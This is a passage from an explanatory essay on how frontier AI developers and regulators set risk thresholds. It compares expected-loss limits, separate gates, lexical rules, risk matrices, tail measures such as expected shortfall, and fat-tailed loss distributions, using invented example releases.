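# Frontier AI Risk Thresholds: Multiplying Likelihood and Severity or Gating Them Separately

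## What risk thresholds decide and what goes into them

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems. A company that builds one has to decide whether to start a large training run, whether to let its own staff use the finished model, and whether to release it. A risk threshold is a limit, set before such a decision, on the likelihood and severity of the harm that the company will accept. If the estimated risk is above the limit, the company must make the model safer or stop. Regulators can also set these limits. People who agree that limits are needed still disagree about how to combine likelihood with severity. One can multiply them, put a separate limit on each, or deal with the worst harms before weighing anything else, and the choice can change the decision about the same model.

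### Whether to train, use or release

In November 2026 all of these decisions were in dispute at two leading developers. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, which described a debate over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only and whether to train new ones at all. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem of controlling the strongest models, while others wanted companies to stop training.

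The same month, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, though no incident had forced it to. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes chief executive Dario Amodei's explanation that the company had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security" than it had at the time. Alignment is roughly how reliably a model does what its developers intend.

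Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that outsiders know far less about how companies approve a model for internal use than for release, although the most advanced systems often run inside the company first. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, covers more than release. Under Commitment 4, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, signatories decide whether to proceed with developing, marketing or using a model based on whether they find its risks acceptable.

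*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that going ahead with a system always means accepting some risk. In its example, a company that deploys a system might be accepting a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone acquires a biological weapon by following the system's instructions. Nobody can measure such a figure well. There are few past incidents to count, so estimates have to come from modelling and expert judgement, which are weakest for rare and very harmful events. In a 2024 public consultation run alongside a survey of experts, one respondent said that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability" (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*). The relevant knowledge is also divided between companies, which know what their systems can do and how customers use them, and governments,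 which hold the intelligence about attackers and society's weak points.

For this reason, Koessler and colleagues advise against basing a decision on risk estimates alone. They still want companies to write down the limit early. Companies already judge how much risk is acceptable every time they proceed, if only implicitly, and a company that sees its estimate before choosing a limit has a strong incentive to call the estimated risk acceptable.

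### Likelihood, severity and what safeguards leave behind

The usual definition of risk comes from product safety. *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for writers of safety standards, defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, but it doesn't specify how to combine them.

Likelihood is the probability that a stated harm occurs in a stated period. ISO/IEC break it into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chances of avoiding or limiting the harm. For a model that could help someone attack a power grid, exposure depends on how many people with a motive can access the model. The hazardous event is a successful attack, and whether harm follows depends on how fast the grid's operators notice and restore supply. Testing the model cannot establish the likelihood by itself, because the likelihood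 also depends on factors outside the model.

Severity is the size of the harm if it occurs, in deaths, money or another stated unit. Assessors may express likelihood and severity as numbers, as ranges (1–5%, or 10,000 to 100,000 deaths) or as words such as "likely" or "severe". Multiplying the two requires numbers, or at least ranges, which are hard to assign to some harms. Ziosi and colleagues give discrimination and human rights violations as cases where even rough scales work badly.

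A likelihood is also meaningless without a specified time period. Aviation regulators measure likelihood per flight-hour, and nuclear regulators measure it per reactor-year. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months may fit the business cycle, but they acknowledge that a terrorist group might need several years to develop a biological weapon, and any harm after the 12 months would not be counted. A shorter period requires a stricter limit because it covers a smaller share of the total risk.

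A safeguard is any measure that lowers the likelihood or severity of harm, such as a misuse filter, a limit on who gets access, or security around the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up). Residual risk is the risk that remains with safeguards in place. In the standard procedure, the developer estimates the risk, compares it with the limit, and, if the risk is too high, adds safeguards and repeats the process. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes a similar step in a template for company policies. The developer compares its risk results with predefined tiers and checks its safeguards against the measured level of risk before development, release or use.

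ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and hold that every product keeps some residual risk after risk reduction. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, makes a similar point about AI. He also objects to picturing AI development as a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the chance depends on how developers train, test and guard their models. This complicates setting a threshold, because the likelihood that goes into the decision is partly a forecast of the company's own future conduct.

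Many AI risks make an existing danger worse. Criminals mounted cyberattacks before they had language models, so a limit on the total risk of cyberattack would be little help in judging any one release. For such cases Koessler and colleagues prefer marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to a stated baseline. They want it measured in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The weakness of this measure is that developers can choose different baselines. Ziosi and colleagues found them comparing their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models. If every developer compares its new model with the latest rival, each increase in risk can look small while the total risk keeps growing.

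### Risk, capability and compute thresholds

Because risk is hard to estimate, companies and governments often set limits on something easier to measure. Koessler and colleagues sort thresholds by what each one limits.

A compute threshold is a limit on the amount of calculation used to train a model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Developers can forecast that number before training starts, but it is only loosely linked to harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, warns in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that such a limit can miss small models with dangerous abilities and leave evaluators with too many large, harmless ones to test.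 Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that need a closer look.

A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers required safeguards or a halt. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that can provide clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Tests can show, at least roughly, whether a model has reached that level, and ability is much more directly tied to harm than a count of operations is. But a capability threshold leaves out who has access to the model, how many of them want to do damage and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues complain that companies setting these thresholds mostly ask whether an ability could cause a catastrophe and neglect how likely that is.

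A risk threshold sets a limit directly on the likelihood and severity of harm. For instance, it might require that a release raise the probability of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by no more than a given number of percentage points. American aviation has used this approach for decades, with a standard that the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Risk thresholds can measure different dangers in the same unit, which helps a company avoid being accidentally stricter about biological risks than about hacking. But they depend entirely on estimates of likelihood and severity, and people turned to proxies for risk because those estimates are weak.

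Ziosi and colleagues describe capability thresholds, which serve as proxies for risk, as currently the usual practice among frontier companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's policy 0% on stating its risk tolerance as a numerical severity times a numerical probability, because the policy assigned no probability to any of its risks. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

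People use these terms inconsistently. In 2023 OpenAI used "risk thresholds" for limits it had defined by what models could do. Schuett and colleagues warn that some practitioners use "capability threshold" to mean an ability together with the safeguards it requires, while others mean only the ability. Schuett and colleagues reserve "red line" for an ability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards, but that term has no agreed meaning either. The Frontier Model Forum adds outcome-based thresholds, for which the developer names an intolerable outcome, describes how someone could misuse a model to bring it about, and tests whether the model would uniquely enable that.

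Schuett and colleagues invited 379 experts to take part in a survey in autumn 2024, and 166 did. Respondents generally favoured using several types of threshold, each for its own purpose, and widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable. The idea of a single risk threshold for unacceptable risks scored −0.67 on a scale from −2 to +2. The researchers did not directly ask whether thresholds are a good tool, and they concede that their questions may have implied that thresholds are.

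### Three rules for reaching a verdict

The type of threshold determines what the developer measures, but choosing a risk threshold still leaves open how to combine several measurements into one answer. Koessler and colleagues allow a risk threshold to be either a single figure, such as an expected loss, or a series of likelihood and severity pairs, in which the permitted likelihood falls as severity rises.

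**Expected loss below a limit.** Expected loss is the likelihood of each harm times its severity, summed over all harms. With *p* for likelihood, *s* for severity and *L* for the limit, the developer may proceed if

p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ ≤ L

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) shows how the terms can be derived. It divides the risk into distinct scenarios and assigns each one three values: how many times a year someone starts the chain of events, the probability that the chain then runs to completion, and the resulting harm. Multiplying the frequency by the probability gives the expected number of occurrences a year, which is almost equal to *p* for rare events.

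**Every gate passed separately.** A gate is a condition that a model must meet by itself, whatever its results elsewhere. With *x* for each measured quantity and *t* for its limit, the developer may proceed if

x₁ ≤ t₁ and x₂ ≤ t₂ and … and xₘ ≤ tₘ

The quantities can have different units. One may be the severity of the worst plausible harm, another a score on a test of dangerous abilities, and a third the share of attacks that get past the safeguards. Gates can also come in sequence. For example, a model that scores below a capability threshold goes ahead, while one that scores above it must pass a further gate on its safeguards.

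American rules for rocket launches have capped risks both separately and in total. According to Koessler and colleagues, regulators used to cap the risks from explosive debris, toxic release and blast at 30 × 10⁻⁶ each, then replaced the three caps with a single cap of 1 × 10⁻⁴ on their total, which hardly changed the overall allowance. But a launch with a debris risk of 40 × 10⁻⁶ and almost no risk from the other two sources would fail under the separate caps and pass under the combined one. AI has no settled practice on this. Ziosi and colleagues list it as an open question whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

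**Worst harms first.** A lexical rule settles the most important criterion before it turns to the next, much as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter before their second. Let *W* be the worst class of harm, say any loss of $1 trillion or more, let *ε* be the highest likelihood of it that the decision-maker will allow, and let *V* be the value of an option on every other count, smaller harms and benefits included. Then

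keep only the options with P(W) ≤ ε; among those, choose the one with the highest V

The condition on *W* works like a gate and rules out any option that fails it, however large the benefit. The rest of the rule compares the remaining options, and here a large benefit may outweigh a moderate harm. Not releasing the model is normally one of the options considered.

### Releases A, B and C

Each rule can be tried on the same three imaginary releases, whose figures are all invented. Each release could cause only one harm, the period is one year, and all damage is measured in money, which leaves aside the hard question of what a life is worth.

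| Release | Chance of the harm in one year | Loss if it happens | Capability score | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | $1 billion | Below the threshold | Already counted in the chance |
| B | 1 in 10,000 | $1 trillion | Just below the threshold | Already counted in the chance |
| C | 1 in 100 before safeguards | $1 trillion | Above the threshold | Developer claims they cut the chance 1,000-fold |

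The table gives residual risk for A and B, but for C it gives the risk before safeguards and a claim about how much the safeguards reduce it. If the claim is right, C's residual chance is 1 in 100,000. If the safeguards cut the chance only tenfold, it is 1 in 1,000.

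## Multiplying likelihood by severity

Expected loss, the sum of each harm's likelihood times its severity, is the average loss over many imagined repetitions of the same year.

### From attack scenarios to an annual loss

Analysts have tried this arithmetic on AI-assisted cyberattacks, where they at least have past losses to start from. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each kind they multiplied four quantities:

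expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The chance of success is itself a product, because an attacker has to complete several steps. An intruder with a 50% chance of getting into a network, a 40% chance of then spreading through it, and a 50% chance of then extracting a ransom succeeds 10% of the time. When either of two methods would be enough, the analyst multiplies their chances of failure and subtracts the result from 1. If phishing works 20% of the time and a software flaw works 10% of the time, and the two are independent, the intruder gets in with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28%.

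When success requires several steps, AI that helps with only one of them can raise the overall chance by a limited amount. For example, someone who already has a 50% chance of finding the right instructions for a weapon can at most double their overall chance of success by getting perfect instructions, as long as the laboratory work stays just as hard.

Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate how AI would change each quantity for ransomware attacks on small businesses, and nine took part. Each expert gave 50 estimates per round over two rounds, with a discussion in between. This was too slow to repeat for every scenario, so for the rest the researchers used a language model posing as five different experts. On the ransomware scenario, where they could compare the two, the human experts expected much larger increases in risk than the model did, in places by more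 than a factor of ten. A few very high values also pulled the human average above the middle half of the human estimates. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

Multiplying average likelihood by average severity can also give the wrong expected loss. Suppose that attackers are equally likely to be weak, with a 1% chance of doing $1 billion of damage, or strong, with a 9% chance of doing $9 billion. The average chance is 5% and the average damage is $5 billion, which multiply to $250 million. But the expected loss is $10 million if the attackers are weak and $810 million if they are strong, which average $410 million. The product of the averages is too low because it ignores that high likelihood and high damage go together. Murray and colleagues preserved such links by running thousands of simulated draws and taking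 all the quantities in each draw from the same expert.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) also compares a total with a limit. It starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year without AI. It then estimates that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add $67.9 billion a year through more frequent and more successful attacks. Its reference point is $1 billion, a figure from California's AI safety law, SB-53. Restrictions on access would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access to bring the added cost below $1 billion.

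Most of the inputs behind these figures are guesses. Anterola and colleagues chose the attack volumes and the effects of access restrictions themselves, and the $500 billion has a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The comparison is also uneven, because the California figure applies to a single incident, while most of the $67.9 billion comes from huge numbers of small frauds and infections over a year. Their model leaves out AI's help to defenders. To check how much this matters, they removed phishing and common malware entirely, which left $18.25 billion. They therefore rely only on the conclusion that the estimate for public access exceeds $1 billion, and they intend the calculation to help set capability thresholds, not to decide releases.

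The final step, adding up expected losses across scenarios, gives the correct total even when one scenario makes another more likely, but only if the analyst counts each loss once. Attackers often steal passwords to launch ransomware, so an analyst who lists password theft and ransomware separately may count the same damage twice. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap in this way.

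### What a single total makes possible

Expected loss is attractive mainly because it puts different kinds of risk on one scale. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* notes that if an organisation can express all its losses in common terms, such as money, it can rank them together.

Adding up expected losses also reveals risks that are small individually but large together. Reviewers who assess ten scenarios separately might find an expected loss of $20 million tolerable in each, even though the total is $200 million.

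The same arithmetic shows which safeguard reduces the expected loss most. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) recommends quantitative modelling partly because it makes clear whether a measure reduces the likelihood of harm or its severity. For release A, with its 10% chance of a $1 billion loss, a misuse filter that cuts the chance to 4% would save $60 million a year on average, and a recovery plan that cuts the loss to $700 million would save $30 million. If the two cost the same, the filter is the better choice. Once the filter is in place, the recovery plan would save only $12 million a year, because there would be fewer disasters to recover from.

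Numbers are also easier to prove wrong than words. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* gives the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage. If recorded damage hardly changes, reviewers know to re-examine the model. They could not check a prediction that damage would rise "significantly" in the same way.

All of these benefits depend on usable estimates. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative accepts that the error bars are too wide for some AI risks, and proposes that assessors describe scenarios for those risks instead. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues set out the same multiplication as for cyberattacks but found too little evidence to put a number on the result.

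### Whether dollars or deaths measure how bad a loss is

There is also a theoretical argument for averaging. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about choices between gambles. It applies to anyone whose preferences meet these conditions:

- They can compare any two gambles, and their rankings never run in a circle.
- No outcome is so bad that they would refuse every gamble containing it, however small its chance.
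- If they prefer one gamble to another, they still do after someone mixes the same chance of a third outcome into both.

Such a person chooses as if they had given every outcome a number, called its utility, and always picked the gamble with the highest average utility. *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), a post on the management blog Eight to Late, lists a related theory among the few risk assessment methods that have a solid logical basis.

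Call the badness of a loss its disutility, *D*. The theorem supports ranking risks by

p₁D(s₁) + p₂D(s₂) + … + pₙD(sₙ)

That gives the same ranking as expected dollars only if *D* rises in proportion to dollars. For most households it doesn't, which is why people pay more in home insurance premiums each year than the average payout to avoid the risk of losing everything.

A society can absorb more than a household, but a $1 trillion loss could still be more than 1,000 times as bad as a $1 billion loss if it bankrupted insurers and left nobody able to pay for rebuilding. If it is 5,000 times as bad, and the $1 billion loss counts as 1 unit of disutility, then release A's 10% chance of the smaller loss has an expected disutility of 0.1, and release B's 1 in 10,000 chance of the larger loss has 0.5. B is then five times as bad as A, although both have the same expected loss in dollars. The objection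 that averages hide rare catastrophes starts from cases like this one.

Counting deaths avoids putting a price on life but has similar problems. A death count leaves out injuries and economic collapse. It is also the same for 1,000 deaths scattered across a country as for the loss of a town of 1,000 people, though many would say losing the town is worse because it also destroys a community. An event that killed everyone would also prevent all later generations from existing, and a death count doesn't include that loss.

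Converting deaths into dollars also requires assuming a value for a statistical life. Economists usually estimate this value from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk, and it may not apply to a pandemic. Anterola and colleagues measured harm in casualties in their biological model to avoid "a contestable conversion parameter".

The theorem also gives less support to a fixed limit on expected loss than to a ranking of options. Someone who followed it would compare the benefits and harms of releasing the model with those of not releasing it. They might release a very useful model with an expected loss of $200 million but not a useless one with an expected loss of $20 million. A company that caps expected loss alone uses a simpler rule, perhaps because it doesn't trust its own estimates of the benefits.

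### Releases A, B and C under a $150 million limit

Suppose the developer limits each release to an expected loss of $150 million a year, and that C's safeguards work as well as the developer claims.

| Release | Calculation | Expected loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 × $1 billion | $100 million | Pass |
| B | 0.0001 × $1 trillion | $100 million | Pass |
| C | 0.01 × 0.001 × $1 trillion | $10 million | Pass |

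A and B are equivalent under this rule, even though A would probably cause a loss within a decade or so and B would probably never cause one. C, the only release above the capability threshold, has the lowest expected loss of the three.

Whether C passes depends almost entirely on the safeguards. Without them, its expected loss would be $10 billion, so they must cut the likelihood of harm at least 67-fold for C to pass. If they cut it only tenfold, the expected loss is $1 billion and C fails.

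B's pass is also fragile because no available test could distinguish a 1 in 10,000 chance from a 1 in 6,000 chance. If the true chance were 1 in 6,000, B's expected loss would be about $167 million and it would fail. The same proportional error would make A fail too, but with a 10% annual chance, a few years of incidents across similar products would start to show whether the estimate was badly off.

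The limit also applies to each release separately, so a company could have all three approved, for a total expected loss of $210 million. If the purpose is to protect the public, the company or its regulator also needs a limit on the total.

### Multiplying ranks instead of quantities

When analysts lack good figures, they often score likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 or 1 to 10 and multiply the scores. The product resembles an expected loss but lacks the properties that make expected loss useful.

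Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, uses types of scale to explain the difference. On a ratio scale, such as weight or probability, 4 is twice 2. On an ordinal scale, such as finishing places in a race, the numbers give only the order. The second-place runner did not take twice as long as the winner, and multiplying two finishing places gives a meaningless number.

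Engineers have multiplied ranks for decades in failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a method for finding the ways in which a product could fail. They give each fault a rank from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often it occurs, and for how hard it is to detect before it does harm. The product of the three is the risk priority number, and the team works on the highest numbers first. With invented ranks for two faults in a car:

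| Fault | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes fail without warning | 10 | 2 | 3 | 60 |
| Heater blows cold air | 4 | 5 | 4 | 80 |

The heater gets priority over the brakes, but nobody can tell from 60 and 80 whether it should, because the ranks don't measure how much worse brake failure is. The priority could be justified if, for instance, brake failure were so rare that the heater caused more total harm.

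If the severity numbers instead double at each step, the ten levels become 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512. The faults and the order of the levels stay the same, but the brakes now score 512 × 2 × 3 = 3,072 and the heater 8 × 5 × 4 = 160. Both sets of labels are legitimate for an ordinal scale, yet they rank the two faults in opposite orders.

Krisper also objects to the detection rank, because making a fault easier to detect can sharply lower its score without making the hazard less severe. The car industry has since replaced risk priority numbers with a method that starts with severity.

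An analyst can add ranks if each step on both scales stands for the same fixed multiple, such as ten, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities. A separate hazard analysis for cars adds ranks on roughly logarithmic scales. Krisper criticizes its vague boundaries between levels. One level of exposure covers situations that occur "a few times a year" for most drivers and the next covers "once a month or more" for an average driver, so it is unclear where six times a year belongs. Moving a borderline case down a level can halve the cost of developing the product.

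### Cox's case against risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with bands of likelihood on one axis and bands of severity on the other. Each cell has a colour, usually green for acceptable, yellow for caution and red for unacceptable. Assessors don't have to multiply anything, but most people read the colours as a rough guide to expected loss.

Cox (2008) tested that reading mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example fewer than 10%. One reason is that very different risks end up in the same cell. If the lowest band covers every likelihood below 1 in 1,000, release B shares a cell with a release that has a one-in-a-million chance of the same $1 trillion loss, although B's expected loss is 100 times as high.

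Assessors can also rank risks in the wrong order. Krisper retells Cox's example of two fuel leaks rated under an American military standard. The first leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the second spills ten pounds once a week. Both would arguably get the highest frequency rating, but the second would get a higher severity rating and so a higher priority, even though the first loses 52.5 pounds of fuel a week.

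Cox's most serious finding is that a matrix can do worse than chance when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that the more severe hazards tend to be the rarer ones. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, set out his demonstration. It uses a grid of four cells: low risk where frequency and severity are both low, high risk where both are high, and medium risk in the other two. The hazards all lie on a line

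frequency = z − severity

For example, suppose frequency and severity are both scored from 0 to 1, the boundary between low and high is 0.5, and *z* is 0.75. A hazard with severity 0.1 has frequency 0.65, so it falls in a medium cell, and its expected loss is 0.065. A hazard with severity 0.4 has frequency 0.35, so it falls in the low cell, but its expected loss is 0.14, more than twice as much. The same reversal happens for every other pair of medium and low hazards on this line, apart from ties at the boundaries. A manager who relied on the matrix would therefore get all of those comparisons wrong, which is worse than the half they would get wrong on average by guessing at random.

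The result depends on how frequency and severity are related across hazards, as well as on the grid. In a passage quoted by Wolters Kluwer, Cox accepted that matrices can be very useful when the two rise together. But he thought negative correlation might be common in practice. Vatanpour and colleagues argue that it is to be expected because risk managers have already worked to make the worst hazards rare. Releases A and B also fit this pattern, since the larger loss is less likely.

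Vatanpour and colleagues then tested the problem on real data, using the frequency and severity of 12 infection hazards from blood transfusions in Canada. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation of −0.81, yet the matrix's colours still put the observed risks in the right order, although the low-risk category contained risks that differed 1,000-fold. The matrix ranked risks in the wrong order only after the researchers added four artificial hazards to fill a gap in the data. They concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not drive them, which seems a fair reading of the results.

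Better colouring can prevent some errors. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the rules that Cox proposed. Every risk in a red cell should be greater than every risk in a green one, a small increase in likelihood and severity should not move a risk straight from green to red, and equal risks should get the same colour as far as a grid allows. Cox proved that these rules require the entire bottom row and left column to be green. The bottom row includes likelihoods down to zero, so even its most severe cell contains some risks with almost no expected loss.

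An AI risk matrix that follows expected loss has to colour the cell for extremely unlikely, catastrophic harms green, because it is in the bottom row. A company that colours it red may have good reasons, but it is no longer ranking risks by expected loss. Many organisations break Cox's rules without meaning to. JPT, a publication of the Society of Petroleum Engineers, reported that most of the papers examined in one review had coloured their matrices inconsistently, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones.

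### Numerical scores in company frameworks

NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and also publishes models, has a framework with an explicit scoring formula. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, define the risk of each hazard as likelihood × severity × observability, and calculate it as

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency scores range from 1 to 4. Each of the other four items scores 0.5, 1 or 2, with more points for harms that are longer-lasting, faster, harder to detect or less predictable. The total runs from 1 to 64.

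The formula is similar to a risk priority number and has the same weakness, since all its inputs are ranks. Its definition of severity is also unusual because it has no term for the size of the harm. One death and a million deaths are equally permanent. A pandemic that built up gradually would score 2.5 for severity, while a sudden permanent injury to one person would score 4.

Suppose that assessors of the two invented releases give A a frequency score of 3 and B a frequency score of 1, and give both a 3 for severity and a 3 for observability. A then scores 27 and B scores 9, although their expected losses are equal. The formula reduces the 1,000-fold difference in likelihood to a threefold one and removes the 1,000-fold difference in damage.

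Simkin and colleagues say the exact score of a single risk offers little insight. They want to help engineers compare risks and choose between safeguards. Their sample entry, for a model that could spread disinformation, starts at 49 and falls to 5 after measures such as blocking harmful prompts and limiting the rate of use. No combination of points in their scoring table gives 49, and the nearest possible score is 48.

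NVIDIA bases its approvals on a different number. A preliminary assessment rates the model from 1 to 5 on its intended use, capabilities and autonomy. The highest of the three becomes the model's risk category, so a low rating for autonomy cannot offset a high one for capabilities. Category 5 models, which include all frontier models, need a detailed assessment and approval from an independent committee. NVIDIA was not developing frontier models when the framework took effect in August 2025, so it had not yet applied the framework to the hardest cases.

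The leading developers describe their risk thresholds in words. Anterola and colleagues compared the spring 2026 cyber and biological thresholds of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and none contains a numerical score. Google DeepMind's wording is the closest to expected loss. Its thresholds refer to "additional expected harm at severe scale" but give no figure for "severe". Anthropic also uses expected damages as part of an overall judgement about risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* assessed 12 companies and scored all of them below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because their thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

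## How averages can hide rare catastrophes

Releases A and B both have an expected loss of $100 million a year, but B's losses are much rarer and larger. A company running ten models like A would suffer about one $1 billion loss a year, which it could budget for and learn from. With ten models like B, it would have a 99.9% chance of no loss in a given year and a 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion loss. It could go years without a warning and then cause more damage than it could pay for.

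### Risk as a curve

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, objected to the phrase "probability times consequence" because it treats an unlikely disaster and a likely minor accident as the same thing. They divided risk analysis into three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The answers for each scenario form a triplet of a description *s*, a probability *p* and an amount of damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set:

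R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (sₙ, pₙ, xₙ)}

To turn the set into a curve, the analyst sorts the scenarios by damage and adds up their probabilities, starting with the most damaging. Each point on the curve gives the chance of damage at least that large. For a company using both A and B, the chance of losing at least $1 trillion is 0.01%, and the chance of losing at least $1 billion is about 10.01%.

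The expected loss is the area under this curve. A's curve is a rectangle 10% high that ends at $1 billion. B's is one-thousandth as high and 1,000 times as long, so it has the same area. Reporting only the area discards the shape, which is why Kaplan and Garrick wrote of risk, "It takes a whole curve." They added that a full description needs a family of curves, because analysts are also unsure of the probabilities.

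Recent work on AI uses both ideas. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies the triplets to AI. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for regulating AI through risk budgets, defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a stated period. Under that definition, A and B carry the same risk. Anterola and colleagues also want to base misuse thresholds on expected harm.

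*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) asks for models that can estimate the probability that a system exceeds a specific level of harm within a set time. That probability is one point on the curve, and how A compares with B depends on the level chosen. At $1 billion, A looks 1,000 times as risky as B, but at $100 billion, A has no risk and B has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding that level.

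### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Banks also have to worry about rare, large losses, and they have developed measures that look only at the bad end of the curve. Value at risk at the 99% level is the smallest amount that losses have at least a 99% chance of not exceeding. For a loss *L* and a level *α*:

VaR(α) = the smallest ℓ for which P(L ≤ ℓ) ≥ α

A has only a 90% chance of causing no loss, so its value at risk at the 99% level is $1 billion. B has a 99.99% chance of causing no loss, so its value at risk is zero, and would still be zero if its possible loss were $100 trillion. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) describes value at risk as the most popular measure of its kind in finance, but notes that it ignores the severity of losses in the far tail.

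Expected shortfall at the 99% level is the average loss in the worst 1% of cases. Over 10,000 hypothetical years with each release, that means the 100 years with the largest losses. With release A, each of those years has a $1 billion loss, so the average is $1 billion. With release B, one year has a $1 trillion loss and the other 99 have none, so the average is $10 billion.

| Release | Expected loss | Value at risk (99%) | Expected shortfall (99%) |
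|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 million | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| B | $100 million | Zero | $10 billion |
| C, if safeguards cut the chance 1,000-fold | $10 million | Zero | $1 billion |
| C, if they cut it only tenfold | $1 billion | Zero | $100 billion |

Analysts have to define expected shortfall carefully for all-or-nothing losses like these. A common shortcut averages every loss at or above the value at risk. B's value at risk is zero, so the shortcut would average all 10,000 years and return $100 million, the plain expected loss. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, compared several definitions and identified one that works for any pattern of losses. It averages the value at risk over all levels from *α* up to 100%:

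ES(α) = 1/(1 − α) × ∫ VaR(u) du, with *u* running from α to 1

B's value at risk is zero up to the 99.99% level and $1 trillion above it, so the formula gives 1/0.01 × 0.0001 × $1 trillion = $10 billion.

Value at risk can also be higher for a group of risks held together than the sum of the values for each risk alone. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposed four properties that a measure of risk should have, one of which rules this out. A company with 100 independent releases like B has slightly less than a 1% chance of a trillion-dollar loss in a year, so its value at risk is zero. A 101st release pushes the chance just above 1%, and the company's value at risk jumps to $1 trillion, even though each release has a value at risk of zero on its own. Expected shortfall has all four properties, so it cannot jump in this way.

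But expected shortfall is still an average. For any single harm with a chance below 1%, the 99% expected shortfall is 100 times the expected loss. A release with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $100 billion loss therefore scores $10 billion, the same as B. The measure separates B from A, but it cannot separate two releases with the same expected loss if both harms lie within the worst 1% of outcomes. To do that, a company would have to average over a smaller share of the worst outcomes, where it has even less evidence.

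### Fat tails and Weitzman's dismal theorem

An average loss depends on how quickly the probability of a loss falls as its size grows. A distribution has a fat tail if the probability falls more slowly than exponentially. Suppose a release has a 10% chance of causing at least $1 billion of damage, and the probability drops tenfold for each tenfold rise in damage, to 1% for at least $10 billion and 0.1% for at least $100 billion. This curve passes through the figures for A and B.

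Every tenfold band of damage then adds about $230 million to the expected loss, however large the damage. Ignoring losses above $1 trillion gives an expected loss of about $690 million. Raising the cutoff to $100 trillion gives $1.15 billion, and removing it makes the expected loss infinite.

If the probability instead falls a hundredfold for each tenfold rise in damage, the bands add $180 million, then $18 million, then $1.8 million, and the total approaches $200 million. This tail is also fat, but its expected loss is finite. Ten years of records would contain about one loss above $1 billion under either curve, so they would do little to show which curve is right.

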